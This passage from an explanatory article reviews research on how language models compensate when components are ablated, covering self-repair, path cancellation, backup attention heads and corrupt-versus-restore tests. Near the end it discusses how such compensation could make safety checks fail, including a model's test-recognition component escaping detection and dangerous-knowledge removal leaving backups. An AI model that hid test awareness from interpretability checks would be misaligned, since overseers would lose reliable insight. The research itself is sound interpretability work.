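The theory describes the best representation under these pressures, which ordinary training may not reach. It also assumes that the network reproduces the sources perfectly. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error, the network ignored very rare combinations, so a corner that the data almost never reach may not affect the representation. Ordinary networks often have nonnegative units and penalties on large weights, but these experiments did not include language models.

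### When other components compensate

A more direct way to test a component is to ablate it, usually by replacing its output with zero, its average, or its output on an unrelated text. Inferring that a component doesn't matter because ablating it barely changes the network's behaviour relies on another version of the faithfulness assumption, which fails when other components compensate.

Most of the evidence comes from language models. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score called a logit. Its attention heads and MLP layers add their outputs to a running total, from which the model calculates the logits. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, while MLP layers process each position separately.

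In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 prompts that test factual knowledge. They measured how much each layer directly contributed to the logit of the model's preferred answer, then replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured again. When they replaced an attention layer's output, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late MLP layers, which normally reduce the preferred answer's logit, reduced it less. These effects were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the layer's direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variance.

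Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout taught models to cope with missing parts, but this model had been trained without it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for one model with a billion parameters. They defined self-repair as the part of a head's direct effect that ablation fails to remove. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so ablating a useful head improved the prediction.

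Perhaps 30% of the repair came from normalization, which rescales the running total to a standard size. Removing a head often shrinks the total, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. Another part came from a few neurons that normally erase some of what a head writes. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and its output also causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. This is path cancellation, since the head's indirect effect of −0.7 offsets most of its direct effect of 1.

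### Cancellation in normal operation

In the erasure example, nothing new switches on after the ablation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair generally works this way. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, using pairs that differed only in the claimed fact. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict.

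Instead of deleting these core neurons, they varied the signal by degrees. A dose λ of 1 leaves the signal alone, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 swaps in the value for the opposite statement. They then measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the correct verdict. A backup that switched on only when the core failed would give a flat line followed by a rise. Instead, the contributions roughly followed a straight line,

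contribution = baseline + γ · λ.

The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 components, and negative for 52 of them. A component with a negative slope lowers the verdict as the core raises it, and ablating the core removes that opposition. The weights alone partly predicted how strongly a component was coupled to the core (rank correlation 0.73). The study covers only one task, and its models are far smaller than the strongest ones in use.

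This kind of opposition is also widespread. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the running total in seven families of open models. In five of them, each layer tended to partly reverse what the previous layer had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would mean exactly opposite directions). If two such layers have equally large outputs, the second undoes about a fifth of the first. In some directions, however, the second layer undid roughly all of what the first had added.

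The reversal appeared only later in training, so training, like evolution, can favour parameters whose effects cancel. But most of the cancellation is partial, which makes effects smaller and harder to detect without hiding them completely.

### Removing several components together

Ablating one component at a time is especially misleading when either of two components can do a job alone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines a well-known example in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads help write the correct name, and earlier researchers had identified eight others as backups.

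The correct name's logit is normally 2.57 higher than the wrong name's. Removing the three main heads reduces this gap by only 0.28, because the backup heads' direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each group separately.

Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component if one measures only its activation, its local effect on the output and the result of ablating it alone. Their method therefore ablates each candidate twice, once in the normal model and once with the main heads already removed, and ranks candidates by how much the effect grows. It ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing the main heads to reveal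 a backup resembles the case of the buffered gene, where fixing one gene reveals the effect of another.

The method worked less well where nobody had already mapped the backups. Its scores agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests across four mechanisms, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads it chose completed a known mechanism better than random heads did, and they did better than a stronger comparison in five of the eight.

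Ahmad and colleagues dispute that the backups are dormant. In the same GPT-2 task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed their straight-line law, all with negative slopes. Gong and colleagues' own figures also show that the backups as a group contribute something in the normal model. The disagreement matters for finding such components because a perfectly dormant backup may leave no trace in the intact model, unlike a component that is always opposing others.

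Compensation can also run out. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten information-retrieval heads from a 410-million-parameter model, one after another. The backup response grew, while heads that normally suppress copying weakened. By the tenth removal, almost no suppression was left to release. Extrapolating from the first few ablations could therefore underestimate the damage from later ones.

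Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, explain why the direction of a test matters. A researcher can start from a normal run and replace one component's output with its output on an altered prompt, or start from a run on the altered prompt and restore one component. For two components, the results are as follows:

| How the components work | Corrupt one in a normal run | Restore one in an altered run |
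|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | No change | Behaviour returns |
| Both are needed | Behaviour is lost | No change |

The first test misses backups, and the second misses components that work only together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the two scores differ by an interaction term, which depends on what the rest of the model is doing. Interactions among groups of components can also make a larger ablation less damaging than a smaller one. In GPT-2 small, ablating all 144 attention heads did less damage to the name task than ablating only the 26 heads in the task's known circuit.

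### Acting on a false separation

An engineer who wanted to delete the name-finding ability might remove the three main heads, but about 89% of the correct name's lead would remain. An attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a model could fail in the same way if it deleted the components that normally supply the knowledge but left others that could replace them.

The opposite mistake is to remove components that seem to do nothing. Someone making a model smaller could ablate each backup head separately, find little effect and delete them all. The model might then work normally until something disturbed the main heads.

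A false separation can also lead to a false safety conclusion. Suppose investigators suspect that a component helps a model recognize when someone is testing it. They ablate it, see no change in behaviour, and conclude that the model doesn't use that information. They could be wrong, because another component might have supplied the information, or a second effect of the ablation might have cancelled the first.

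A related problem arises with edits that add something. Patrawala and colleagues found that when they changed how strongly one layer contributed, the next layer adjusted its correction. They suggest this helps explain why researchers often have to amplify a feature enormously to steer a model's behaviour.

Common benchmarks may understate these risks. Researchers test circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from known programs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 of these transformers, and in 99 of them the interaction term was practically zero throughout. A method could do well on these models and still miss backups in a trained model.

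### Where ablation still works

Compensation is usually incomplete, so ablation still provides useful evidence. Rushing and Nanda point out that mapping a circuit often requires knowing only whether a component is important, not its exact effect, and that a few components matter far more than the rest. If a head has an effect of 1 and the model compensates for 70% of it, the remaining 0.3 still stands out among heads with effects of 0.01. They also observed informally that models don't seem to compensate at all for some basic kinds of head.

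Small changes to the prompt make the tests more reliable. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that corrupting components and restoring them ranked the heads almost identically (rank correlation 0.996) in a grammar task where the altered prompt changed one word from singular to plural. In the name task, the correlation was 0.919 when they swapped the two names but 0.509 when they substituted different ones. In larger versions of GPT-2, the correlation fell to 0.15 on the name task and 0.10 on a task about comparing numbers. Researchers can check whether the two tests agree before trusting either.

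A large effect is generally better evidence than no effect, because it doesn't require assuming that nothing cancelled it, but it isn't conclusive. Rushing and Nanda warn that ablation can put a model into states that no real input would produce, and that replacing an output with zero is particularly disruptive.

When an ablation shows no effect, researchers can repeat the test while holding suspected backup components at their normal outputs, so that they can't compensate. Gong and colleagues did this with the eight heads their method ranked highest. Freezing them after removing the main heads caused a further loss of 0.90 logits, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads. But their method must start from a set of main components, and a researcher who finds those by ablating one at a time could miss a mechanism whose parts can all replace one another.
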